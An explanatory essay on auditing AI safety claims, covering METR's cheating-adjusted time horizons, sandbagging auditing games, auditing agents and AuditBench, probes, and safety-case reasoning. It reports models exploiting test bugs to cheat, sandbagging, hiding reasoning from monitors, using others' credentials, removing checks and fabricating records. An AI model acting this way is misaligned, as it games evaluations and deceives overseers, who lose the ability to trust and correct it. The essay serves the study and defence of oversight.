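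METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It counts as cheating any attempt to improve the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
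|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

How an auditor counts cheating can change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the auditor excludes those four tasks. Its time horizon could therefore be under, over or about 20 hours, depending on which method the auditor uses.

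None of the three ways of counting cheating attempts is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheats as failures may underestimate its ability. Counting them as successes credits it with software skills it may not have. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. All three figures also depend on METR having noticed the cheating, since an undetected cheat counts as a success in every row.

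METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and development. This seems reasonable, but the conclusion depends more on OpenAI's scores than METR presumably intended when it started testing.

METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring, because the model misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR says a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

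OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's next flagship model, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of internal coding tasks. Astra was also less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning text, and when OpenAI instructed it to underperform in tests, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI hasn't reported that Astra does this uninstructed. The drop in flags could mean that Astra behaves better or that it is harder to monitor. In a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

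### Auditing games and deliberate underperformance

Auditors can test how well they detect hidden behaviour by looking for behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a concealed behaviour and another team tries to find it. The first team knows what the behaviour is, so it can check whether the second team found it.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game about sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in a test. Sandbagging matters most for claims that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's concern that a model could underperform because a human told it to, or choose to do so to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. In 2025, *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by the outside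 tester Apollo Research, reported that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in staged tests to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's game. The auditors received five models, two of which performed below their ability on some tests. The other three were honest, but two of them had odd, harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, and the third was a small model that looked like a bigger one. In 160 person-hours the auditors read transcripts, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and cleared Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers, writing, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

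The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. They caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but they also cleared the other sandbagger, and got two of five right overall. Tossing a coin for each model would have done slightly better on average. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors could have corrected two more answers with more time, although they reached this view after learning which models were which. The game had too few models and only one team of auditors, so it can't give a reliable detection rate.

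Restoring the hidden ability was easier than detecting that a model was hiding it. Training on a single correct example of a test task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. But an auditor checking a claim about ability doesn't need to know why the original score was low, and can train the model on a few good examples and use the higher score.

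This doesn't work for the invented claim, which is about what the agent does rather than what it can do. Training the agent on examples of careful work would probably make it more careful, and the auditor would no longer be measuring the agent that customers use.

### How much hidden behaviour auditors find

The British game needed days of expert work and produced five answers. AI auditors can play the same game many times from the same starting point. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three such agents:

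- An investigator looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model and trained it to keep secret. Working alone, the investigator found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts. When Anthropic ran many investigators at once and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42 per cent.
- A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers named in advance. In 88 per cent of runs, its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
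- A third held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

The 42 per cent is the success rate for one planted goal over repeated attempts, so it doesn't show that the method would find 42 per cent of different hidden behaviours. Anthropic also developed and tested the investigator on the same game, which may have made the result look better. The 7 out of 10 result comes from a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent.

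*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) is a larger benchmark of 56 models. Each was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It found the behaviour about 37 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and over 50 per cent with the best tools.

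These averages conceal large differences between models. The investigator easily found flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply. It had far more trouble with a model that gave unfailingly enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, because the investigator rarely presented itself as an Anthropic researcher. For some models that subtly opposed AI regulation, ordinary conversation did not reveal the behaviour in any run, so sixteen clean audits of such a model provide no more assurance than one.

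Sheshadri and colleagues also counted an audit as a success if any of up to ten guesses was right. This is a sensible way to compare tools, but a real auditor who gave a developer ten suspicions, at most one of them correct, would still have a lot of work to do.

### What a clean audit is worth

Detection rates let an auditor calculate how much a clean audit should change their mind. Suppose the auditor of the invented agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent has a hidden behaviour that would make the company's claim false. They use a method that finds 42 per cent of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing.

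Imagine 1,000 agents like this one. We would expect 100 of them to have a hidden behaviour, and the method would find it in 42 and miss it in 58. The 900 honest agents would also pass. The auditor would therefore see 958 clean audits, and 58 of those agents would have a hidden behaviour:

58 / 958 ≈ 6 per cent

The clean audit reduces the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10 to about 6 per cent. In general, if *h* is the probability before the audit and *d* is the share of such behaviours that the method finds, the probability after a clean audit is *h*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *hd*).

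| Share of hidden behaviours the method finds | Probability after a clean audit, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 13% | 8.8% |
| 37% | 6.5% |
| 42% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Customers of the invented agent break even when the probability that the claim is false is 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent. If a hidden behaviour is the auditor's only remaining doubt, a method that finds half of such behaviours would reduce the probability to exactly that level. The best tools in AuditBench find slightly more than half on average, at least when the auditor gets ten guesses. For the hospitals and power companies that need 99.9 per cent confidence, the method would have to find over 99 per cent, and no auditing game has shown a detection rate close to that.

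False alarms make an audit less informative. If the method also flags 20 per cent of honest agents, only 720 of the 900 will pass, and the probability that an agent has a hidden behaviour despite a clean audit rises to 58/778, or 7.5 per cent. The method would also flag 42 agents with a hidden behaviour and 180 without one, so only 19 per cent of alarms would be real. The auditor can follow up each alarm with a test for the specific behaviour, which is much easier than searching for an unknown one. In the British game, the auditors ran out of time for some of the checks that would have helped them.

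Repeating the audit helps only if the second attempt could find what the first one missed. Two independent methods that each find 42 per cent of hidden behaviours would together find 66 per cent. If both found nothing, the probability that the system is hiding something would fall to 3.6 per cent. Two runs of the same method usually miss the same things, so the auditor would do better to change the tools or bring in a different team.

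The starting figure of 10 per cent is a judgment, since nobody knows how common hidden behaviours are in real models. An auditor should therefore publish both the starting figure and the assumed detection rate, so that readers can redo the calculation with their own figures. A reader who starts from 30 per cent, for example, would get about 20 per cent after the same clean audit.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

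All of these calculations use detection rates from planted behaviours, and Anthropic accepts that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative of those in real models.

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant one distinct behaviour and check that the model shows it strongly, while a natural one might be faint or mixed up with many others. The players in an auditing game also know that somebody may have hidden something, and they don't face a release date or pressure from a client. The method of planting also affects how hard a behaviour is to find. AuditBench models that learned their behaviour from written documents were much easier to audit than those that learned it from sample conversations.

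Planted behaviours may also be harder to find, because researchers can train the concealment in directly. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform doesn't need to reason about it, so its reasoning text doesn't reveal it. A model that developed the same behaviour by itself might have to think it through in writing, where an auditor could read it. But it might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which the models with planted behaviours in these games didn't do.

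Infobae reports that OpenAI's own auditing agents have found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were delaying them, and fabricated records without telling the user. So the methods can find misbehaviour that arises naturally in real models, but these cases don't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many others the agents missed.

The auditor of the invented agent could ask an outside research group to plant behaviours in copies of that agent and see how many the audit team finds. Ideally, the planted behaviours would resemble those that would make the claim false, such as using a stray password only in certain departments. The group would also include some unaltered copies to measure false alarms. The detection rate would still come from planted cases, but they would be in the agent being audited and relevant to the claim.

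### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers often examine a model's internal activity with a probe, a simple formula they fit to the model's internal numbers to separate, for example, honest answers from deceptive ones. They also use sparse autoencoders, which break the activity into thousands of patterns that people can try to label.

These tools can help auditors decide where to look. The AuditBench investigator never found some models' opposition to AI regulation by conversation alone. When it used a sparse autoencoder on one of these models, the most active patterns included some related to AI governance and regulatory frameworks, even though the prompts were general. The investigator then confirmed the behaviour by asking the model ordinary questions about regulation.

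A model's internal activity can also help an auditor interpret its actions. Anthropic says its analyses of Mythos 5 indicate that when the model took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it was aware that they were transgressive. If the invented agent used an administrator's password, similar evidence might help show whether it had misread its permissions or knowingly exceeded them. The company would need to fix the two faults differently.

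Researchers can also change a model's internal activity to see how its behaviour changes. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of evaluation awareness. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse, with limited effects on most other tests. One explanation is that the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Another is that wondering whether a request is a test helps the model recognise misuse, so suppressing the signs makes it worse at this than it would be in real use. thezvi thinks it shouldn't be hard to test which explanation is right.

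So far, internal evidence has been much more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for clearing it. A probe detects only what its designers fitted it to detect, so when it finds nothing, the behaviour may be absent or may just look different inside the model. In AuditBench, tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped mainly with models that were easier to audit, and the most successful tools didn't need access to that activity. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which clearly revealed a behaviour when used alone often failed to help the AI investigator, because the investigator used them too little or couldn't separate useful signals from noise.

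The auditors in the British game had a similar problem. Their probes correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives. The auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, but would have done better if they had.

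## Weighing the developer's safety case

The auditor of the hypothetical agent now has test results, some proofs and the findings from a search for hidden behaviour. None of these alone settles whether the agent will take a serious unauthorised action in fewer than one in a million tasks. The company will argue that together they do, and the auditor has to decide whether that argument is sound.

Companies in many dangerous industries present this kind of argument as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes one as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the way people will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a series of accidents made people doubt that following fixed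 design rules was enough. Such rules cover only dangers somebody has already thought of, while a company making a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough overall.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case needs a scope, an objective, evidence and an argument. The scope describes the system and its conditions of use, and the objective states what counts as safe enough. The argument explains why the evidence shows that the system meets the objective, so good test results alone are not a safety case. Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer, so a reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

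*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a common notation in which each claim rests either on evidence or on smaller claims. In one of its hypothetical examples, a developer claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its AI offline within seven days. The developer breaks this into three smaller claims: it will detect the attack within one day, revise its safety case within the next five, and take the AI offline within one more day.

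Those figures add up to seven days only if each step begins as soon as the last one ends. Barrett and colleagues write this assumption into the case as a "side-claim" so a reviewer can challenge it. If the staff have to wait two days for a manager's signature, all three smaller claims could be true while the AI is still running on the eighth day.

### A safety case for the invented agent

Suppose the company submits a case with two arguments, one from test results and one from limits on what the agent can access. Either would be enough if sound.

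| Line of argument | Claim | Evidence | Side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | When the agent has administrator rights, it takes a serious unauthorised action in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks | 30,000 company tests with no failures | The agent behaves the same way in tests as with customers |
| Tests | In all other tasks, it can't take one | A proof about the access controls | The agent uses only the login that the customer gave it |
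| Limits | The agent can do only what is on the list of allowed actions for its task | A proof about the permission checker | The agent uses only the login that the customer gave it |
| Limits | The list includes only what the customer requested or permitted | An engineer's review of the rules that produce the lists | The engineer understood what customers mean by their requests |

The agent has administrator rights in only 1 per cent of tasks, so the two claims in the tests argument together imply that its overall rate of unauthorised actions is below one in a million. The limits argument has a stronger conclusion. If both of its claims are true, the agent can't take an unauthorised action however badly it behaves.

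The two arguments have different weaknesses. If the agent behaves better during tests than it would in use, the test results are misleading but the limits still hold. If the engineer has made a mistake in the rules, the agent may still be well behaved enough not to exploit it.

### Reviewing the case

The auditor could review the case as follows:

1. They restate the argument in their own words and ask the company to confirm that they have understood it.
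2. They list everything the argument assumes, including what the company left out.
3. They search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step that links them.
4. They trace each piece of evidence to its source.
5. They ask what they would expect to see if the claim were false.
6. They record what they took on trust.

Auditors often expose gaps in a developer's argument by restating it more precisely. For example, the developer might write that its tests "cover high-risk tasks". When the auditor restates this as "cover every kind of task in which the agent has administrator rights", the developer might admit that it left out tasks longer than an hour because they cost too much to test.

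Defeaters come in three main types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as customer logs in which the agent repeatedly gives itself access to the payroll. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the discovery that the people who marked the tests never looked at access rights. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the agent may have passed all 30,000 tests, and the marking may have been perfect, but the agent recognised them as tests. The evidence would then be accurate, but it wouldn't show how the agent treats customers.

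Barrett and colleagues suggest a "pre-mortem", in which reviewers imagine that the safety case has failed and ask why it most likely did. They also provide a checklist of common faults, including equivocation, where a word changes meaning partway through an argument. The invented company could easily make this mistake with "unauthorised". In the claim, the word means the customer didn't want the action, but an engineer working on the permission checker may use it for anything that isn't on the list.

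Barrett and colleagues follow Assurance 2.0, a method by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim unsupported, along with every larger claim that depends on it. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or, if the doubt is minor, ask the decision-maker to accept it openly. Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with the defeaters most likely to be right and those easiest to investigate. The auditor could find out in an afternoon whether the markers looked at access rights, but finding out whether the agent recognises tests might take weeks.

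To trace the evidence, the auditor checks the raw test records instead of relying on the company's summary. Suppose the records show that 6,000 of the 30,000 tests were run on version 3.0, not version 3.1. The remaining 24,000 give an upper bound of 1.25 in a million, so the argument from testing no longer supports the claim.

The auditor also has to ask what they would see if the claim were false, because some favourable evidence would look much the same either way. Suppose the company adds that customers reported no serious actions in a trial of 50,000 tasks. If customers notice and report only a quarter of such actions, the chance of no reports would be 78 per cent even at a rate of 20 in a million, compared with about 99 per cent at the claimed rate. The trial should therefore barely change the auditor's confidence. For the same reason, Barrett and colleagues recommend measuring how much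 evidence changes the reviewer's confidence, as well as how high it ends up.

The auditor should record specifically what it took on trust, so that readers can see what could be wrong and how somebody could find out. For example, the auditor could write "The company told us that it gave us every customer log from March, and we didn't check this against its servers" rather than "We relied on information from management," which is too vague to be of much use to a reader.

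### Combining the two arguments

Suppose that after this work the auditor puts the probability that the tests argument fails at 10 per cent, and the probability that the limits argument fails at 20 per cent. Either argument would establish the claim if it were sound, so the claim can be false only if both fail. If the doubts are independent, the probability of this is:

0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

The remaining doubt is 2 per cent. Customers can accept up to about 5.3 per cent, so they could use the agent.

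But both arguments assume the agent uses only the login the customer gave it. If it finds an administrator's password and logs in with that, the permission checker's limits no longer apply, and the agent becomes dangerous in tasks the company thought too safe to test. If this shared assumption accounts for 5 percentage points of the doubt about each argument, there is a 5 per cent chance that both fail together.

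In the other 95 per cent of cases, the tests argument fails for a separate reason with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent, and the limits argument with probability 0.15/0.95, or about 15.8 per cent. The total is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158) ≈ 0.058

Once the auditor notices that the arguments share an assumption, the remaining doubt rises to about 5.8 per cent, nearly three times what it was, even though the auditor's opinion of each argument hasn't changed. The auditor can no longer give customers the confidence they need.

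The calculation also shows where more work would help. If the auditor halves the separate doubt about the tests argument, the total falls only to 5.4 per cent, which is still too high. If they halve the doubt about the shared assumption, it falls to about 3.3 per cent. So a few hundred dollars spent finding out what the agent does with stray passwords could be worth more than another 10,000 ordinary tests.

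### Numbers for a whole safety case

Doubts accumulate within a single line of argument because every step has to hold. Barrett and colleagues used two methods from Assurance 2.0 to calculate the overall confidence in the hypothetical seven-day claim, which depends on three pieces of evidence and four side-claims. The product method multiplies together the confidence in each of these seven components. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts about them and subtracts the total from 100 per cent.

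Both methods require about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component to reach 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. With 95 per cent confidence in each component, the product method would give only 70 per cent confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues also tried lower figures for illustration, such as 60 per cent confidence that monitoring would detect every new attack within a day. The product method then gave 20 per cent confidence in the claim, and the sum of doubts gave zero. The seven-day claim was only a small part of the full case, which would need even higher confidence in each component.

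Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only the product method needs it. Adding up the doubts gives a valid minimum level of confidence however the doubts are related. If several steps share one weakness, the sum counts that weakness more than once and makes the result too pessimistic. Overlap between doubts therefore raises the confidence an auditor can justify in a single line of argument, but lowers the confidence justified by two alternative lines together. A cautious auditor can add the doubts within each line, then look for shared assumptions before multiplying across the lines.

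Both methods also penalise thorough work. If the invented company adds a side-claim it had previously left unstated, the calculated confidence falls, although the case is more honest. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to adjust the figures by hand to correct this, but two reviewers may adjust them differently. They also say that the absolute figures mean little, and that reviewers should use them mainly to compare versions of an argument and find its weakest parts.

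People who work on safety cases are mostly skeptical of quantitative methods. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed these methods negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce complicated evidence to a single trustworthy figure.

To make the figures easier to reproduce, Barrett and colleagues tried using a language model in place of human experts. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini in roles such as economist and futurist, and let them see one another's estimates for up to five rounds. They report that the panel was better calibrated than human forecasters on 100 questions with known answers, meaning that its probabilities matched the outcomes more closely. The panel then judged eight defeaters to a published safety case about cyberattacks. It gave seven of them probabilities of 62 to 73 per cent. It gave the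 eighth, that a model schemes to evade the developer's tests, 19 per cent.

The panel gave similar answers when Barrett and colleagues ran it again. This makes the method reproducible, but it is weak evidence that the answers are right. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, even if one has been told to think like an economist, so it would be unwise to treat their answers as independent opinions.

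Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying to quantify it can improve a safety case. The invented audit supports this. The 5.8 per cent figure comes from three rough judgments and shouldn't be taken literally, but calculating it showed that the agent's use of stray passwords mattered more than any other remaining uncertainty. Such figures are less helpful for the most serious harms, because doubt about the argument can be far larger than the risk being estimated.

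### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which resemble safety cases. METR has reviewed several of them, in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Sabotage here means a model acting by itself, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe.

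| Review | What METR saw besides the public report | METR's view of the conclusion | Main faults METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, sample test data and answers to a checklist | Agreed that the risk was very low | The model might hide bad aims without reasoning about them in writing, and might recognise tests more than Anthropic allowed for |
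| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | Too little analysis of evaluation awareness, and weak evidence about the limits of the model's abilities |
| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | The questions from a staff survey, an internal review and some monitoring results | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report had shown it | A weak survey, and no allowance for AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it |

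METR's 2025 checklist shows why auditors benefit from asking about assumptions directly. In one item, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down incriminating thoughts. If it had, the model might have learned to leave such thoughts out, and clean reasoning text would be less reassuring. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that this might not have been true, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic doesn't seem to have been hiding anything, since it found the problem itself, but the mistake might have stayed in its argument if METR hadn't asked.

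METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a very small check.

An earlier draft of the same review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed many of the issues between the two versions. Reviewers can improve a report this way, but a reader who sees only the final version will think the developer's original reasoning was better than it was. METR avoided this by publishing both sets of figures.

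In March, METR dealt with an error in the opposite direction. Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task when told to, but then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated this ability. METR became slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Any error an auditor learns of should raise its estimate of how many others remain undetected, even if the error made the system look worse than it was.

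METR's agreement in March also depended partly on evidence from outside the report. The public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident, and METR said it would otherwise have been less confident. In May it relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use. Public use is reasonable evidence for a review after release, but nobody has it when the company is deciding whether to release the model.

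### The miscounted survey answer

Anthropic's main evidence in the report that METR reviewed in May was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer they could choose was that this was unlikely, with a probability below 50 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen that answer, each could still have put the chance at 40 per cent.

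Five employees first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them for clarification, then wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question and had been counted as a no. METR suggested the more accurate summary that 15 participants put the probability below 50 per cent after the follow-up and one didn't directly answer.

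The survey was supposed to rule out a dangerous ability, so one dissenting answer out of 16 could matter a great deal if it came from a well-informed employee. Readers could not have discovered the mistake from the published sentence, so the auditor had to trace the claim back to the individual answers.

The follow-up is a problem even with the right count, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers suggested more risk. It could therefore correct mistakes in that direction but not in the other. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Employees could also see from the survey's title that it concerned a particular safety threshold, and the table with the key question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an option for probabilities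 below 1 per cent.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it let METR publish without redactions. It also supplied the information that exposed the miscount. A less honest company could have withheld it, and METR might never have known. METR has acknowledged that during its 2025 review it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's answers, and that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

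### The danger of a case written to persuade

A company that writes a safety case for its own product knows which conclusion it wants, and confirmation bias may lead its staff to look mainly for evidence that supports that conclusion. Buhl and colleagues cite several critics who think safety cases can give false assurance because a good one is so hard to write or review. These critics include Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents.

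The Nimrod Review (2009), an official British inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, describes the best-known example of a failed safety case. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified the fire risk but didn't. Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible had mostly assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

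Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and worry that AI companies could fall into it. They criticize safety cases for AI for mostly arguing that a finished system is safe because nobody found a problem with it. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, not just because the test flights went well. By this standard, the invented company's limits argument is better than its tests argument, since it at least depends on how the company designed the system.

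The usual reply is that explicitly searching for defeaters counters the bias. Barrett and colleagues accept that a developer will argue for its own system, and want someone else to argue against it, as a prosecutor does against a defence lawyer. They suggest that the team attack its own case first, followed by colleagues from elsewhere in the company and then outsiders. In one example they cite, external reviewers found that a missile defence system was vulnerable to an accidental launch. A person involved partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

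The comparison with a court makes the reply sound stronger than it is. A prosecutor can demand evidence and doesn't need the defendant's permission to work on the next case, but an auditor often needs the AI company's permission. A list of defeaters can also become a formality if a developer lists 20 easy doubts and refutes them all. The auditor should write their own list before reading the company's. This should help, but nobody knows how much. Buhl and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

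Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both seem to agree that a persuasive document written at the end of development is not enough.

### Cotra's argument for producing evidence

Ajeya Cotra of METR goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies' safety claims about the risk that people lose control of AI systems. She says these claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests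 may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

Cotra therefore thinks outsiders should work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, finding creative ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Developers could then learn one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Scientists outside the industry, who don't profit from faster development, could join the debate about standards. Readers could judge whether an evaluator had done good work, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable, and notes that METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in left out its prompts and code.

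Cotra's employer does this kind of work, so she has an interest in the conclusion, but her argument is strong where the claims are vague. An auditor can't verify "our models are aligned" and would learn more by examining a hundred cases in which the models misbehaved. The argument is weaker for the invented agent, because the auditor and the company have already agreed on a precise claim. When evidence comes without a claim, nobody has said in advance how much would be enough, so a developer could publish thousands of pages of honest data and leave readers no closer to a decision.

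METR's Frontier Risk Report, the pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is an example of this approach. METR worked as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, and private information about how it used and monitored AI and how quickly its AI was improving.
2. METR combined this with its own tests, public sources and the results of a recent exercise in which it had looked for weaknesses at Anthropic.
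3. It sorted the findings by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).
4. It wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what private information METR could publish.
5. It wrote a public report, which the companies had no right to approve, and sent them a draft a week before publication.

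METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

METR chose the question, so no company could steer it towards a claim that was easy to defend. But the companies had other ways to influence the result. Before approving the use of its private information, any company could have left the pilot without METR telling anyone. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and avoided drawing attention to comparisons between companies. METR disclosed all this and said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. The report is probably more informative than a review of four separate safety cases would have been, but it falls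 short of the openness Cotra wants.

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR has since proposed what evidence developers should produce with its help. METR wants to know what a company's internal incidents show and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse behaviour. It also asks whether internal agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the development of new AI.

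The invented audit also needs new evidence, because the company's two arguments both assume that the agent uses only its own login, and the company has supplied no evidence for this. The auditor could hide working administrator passwords in 1,000 test tasks, in places where careless staff leave them, and read the agent's reasoning text to check that it noticed them. If the agent noticed the passwords and never used one, the auditor could reduce the 5 per cent doubt that the two arguments share. If it logged in with even one, the auditor would have a defeater for both arguments.

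## Deciding what to do when failure would be catastrophic

A serious unauthorised action by the invented agent costs customers about $1 million on average, and afterwards the company can find out what went wrong and fix the agent. Other AI systems could do irreversible harm, for example by helping someone release a dangerous virus. An auditor examining a claim about such a system has the same tests, proofs and arguments available, but needs much stronger evidence from them.

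### Why ordinary methods give out

The worse a failure would be, the lower the acceptable failure rate, which soon drops below anything tests can show. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give the example of a computer for urban trains that must fail less than once in a trillion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a single copy would have to run for about 340 million years without failing to support that claim. Such requirements can still be reasonable. The limit for critical systems in airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one over 30 years.

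*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) returned to the subject after some requirements had become stricter without matching progress in showing that systems met them. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but Littlewood and Strigini thought this mostly moved the doubt elsewhere, for instance to whether the test equipment was trustworthy.

Engineers also learn to make things safe by studying failures. Staff in Tyler were able to reproduce the Therac-25's fault after two overdoses, but a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

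The developer and the auditor also face more pressure, because the most dangerous systems are often the most valuable. When METR published its findings about Anthropic in November 2026, the company was planning to go public later that month, in what NDTV said could be the biggest stock offering ever.

A researcher who welcomed METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report said it was unclear how well such reviews would work when the risk was large, or plausibly large, and people were under more pressure. The researcher considered a bad or biased reviewer a particularly serious threat. METR had admitted that its practices wouldn't withstand a developer trying to game the review.

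The best evidence so far on the researcher's question is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which came out in the same month as the planned offering. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So a reviewer disagreed in public with a developer that had a lot to lose, though both thought the risk was low. We don't know what would happen if a reviewer decided that a model was too dangerous to use and the developer disagreed.

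### The chance that the argument is wrong

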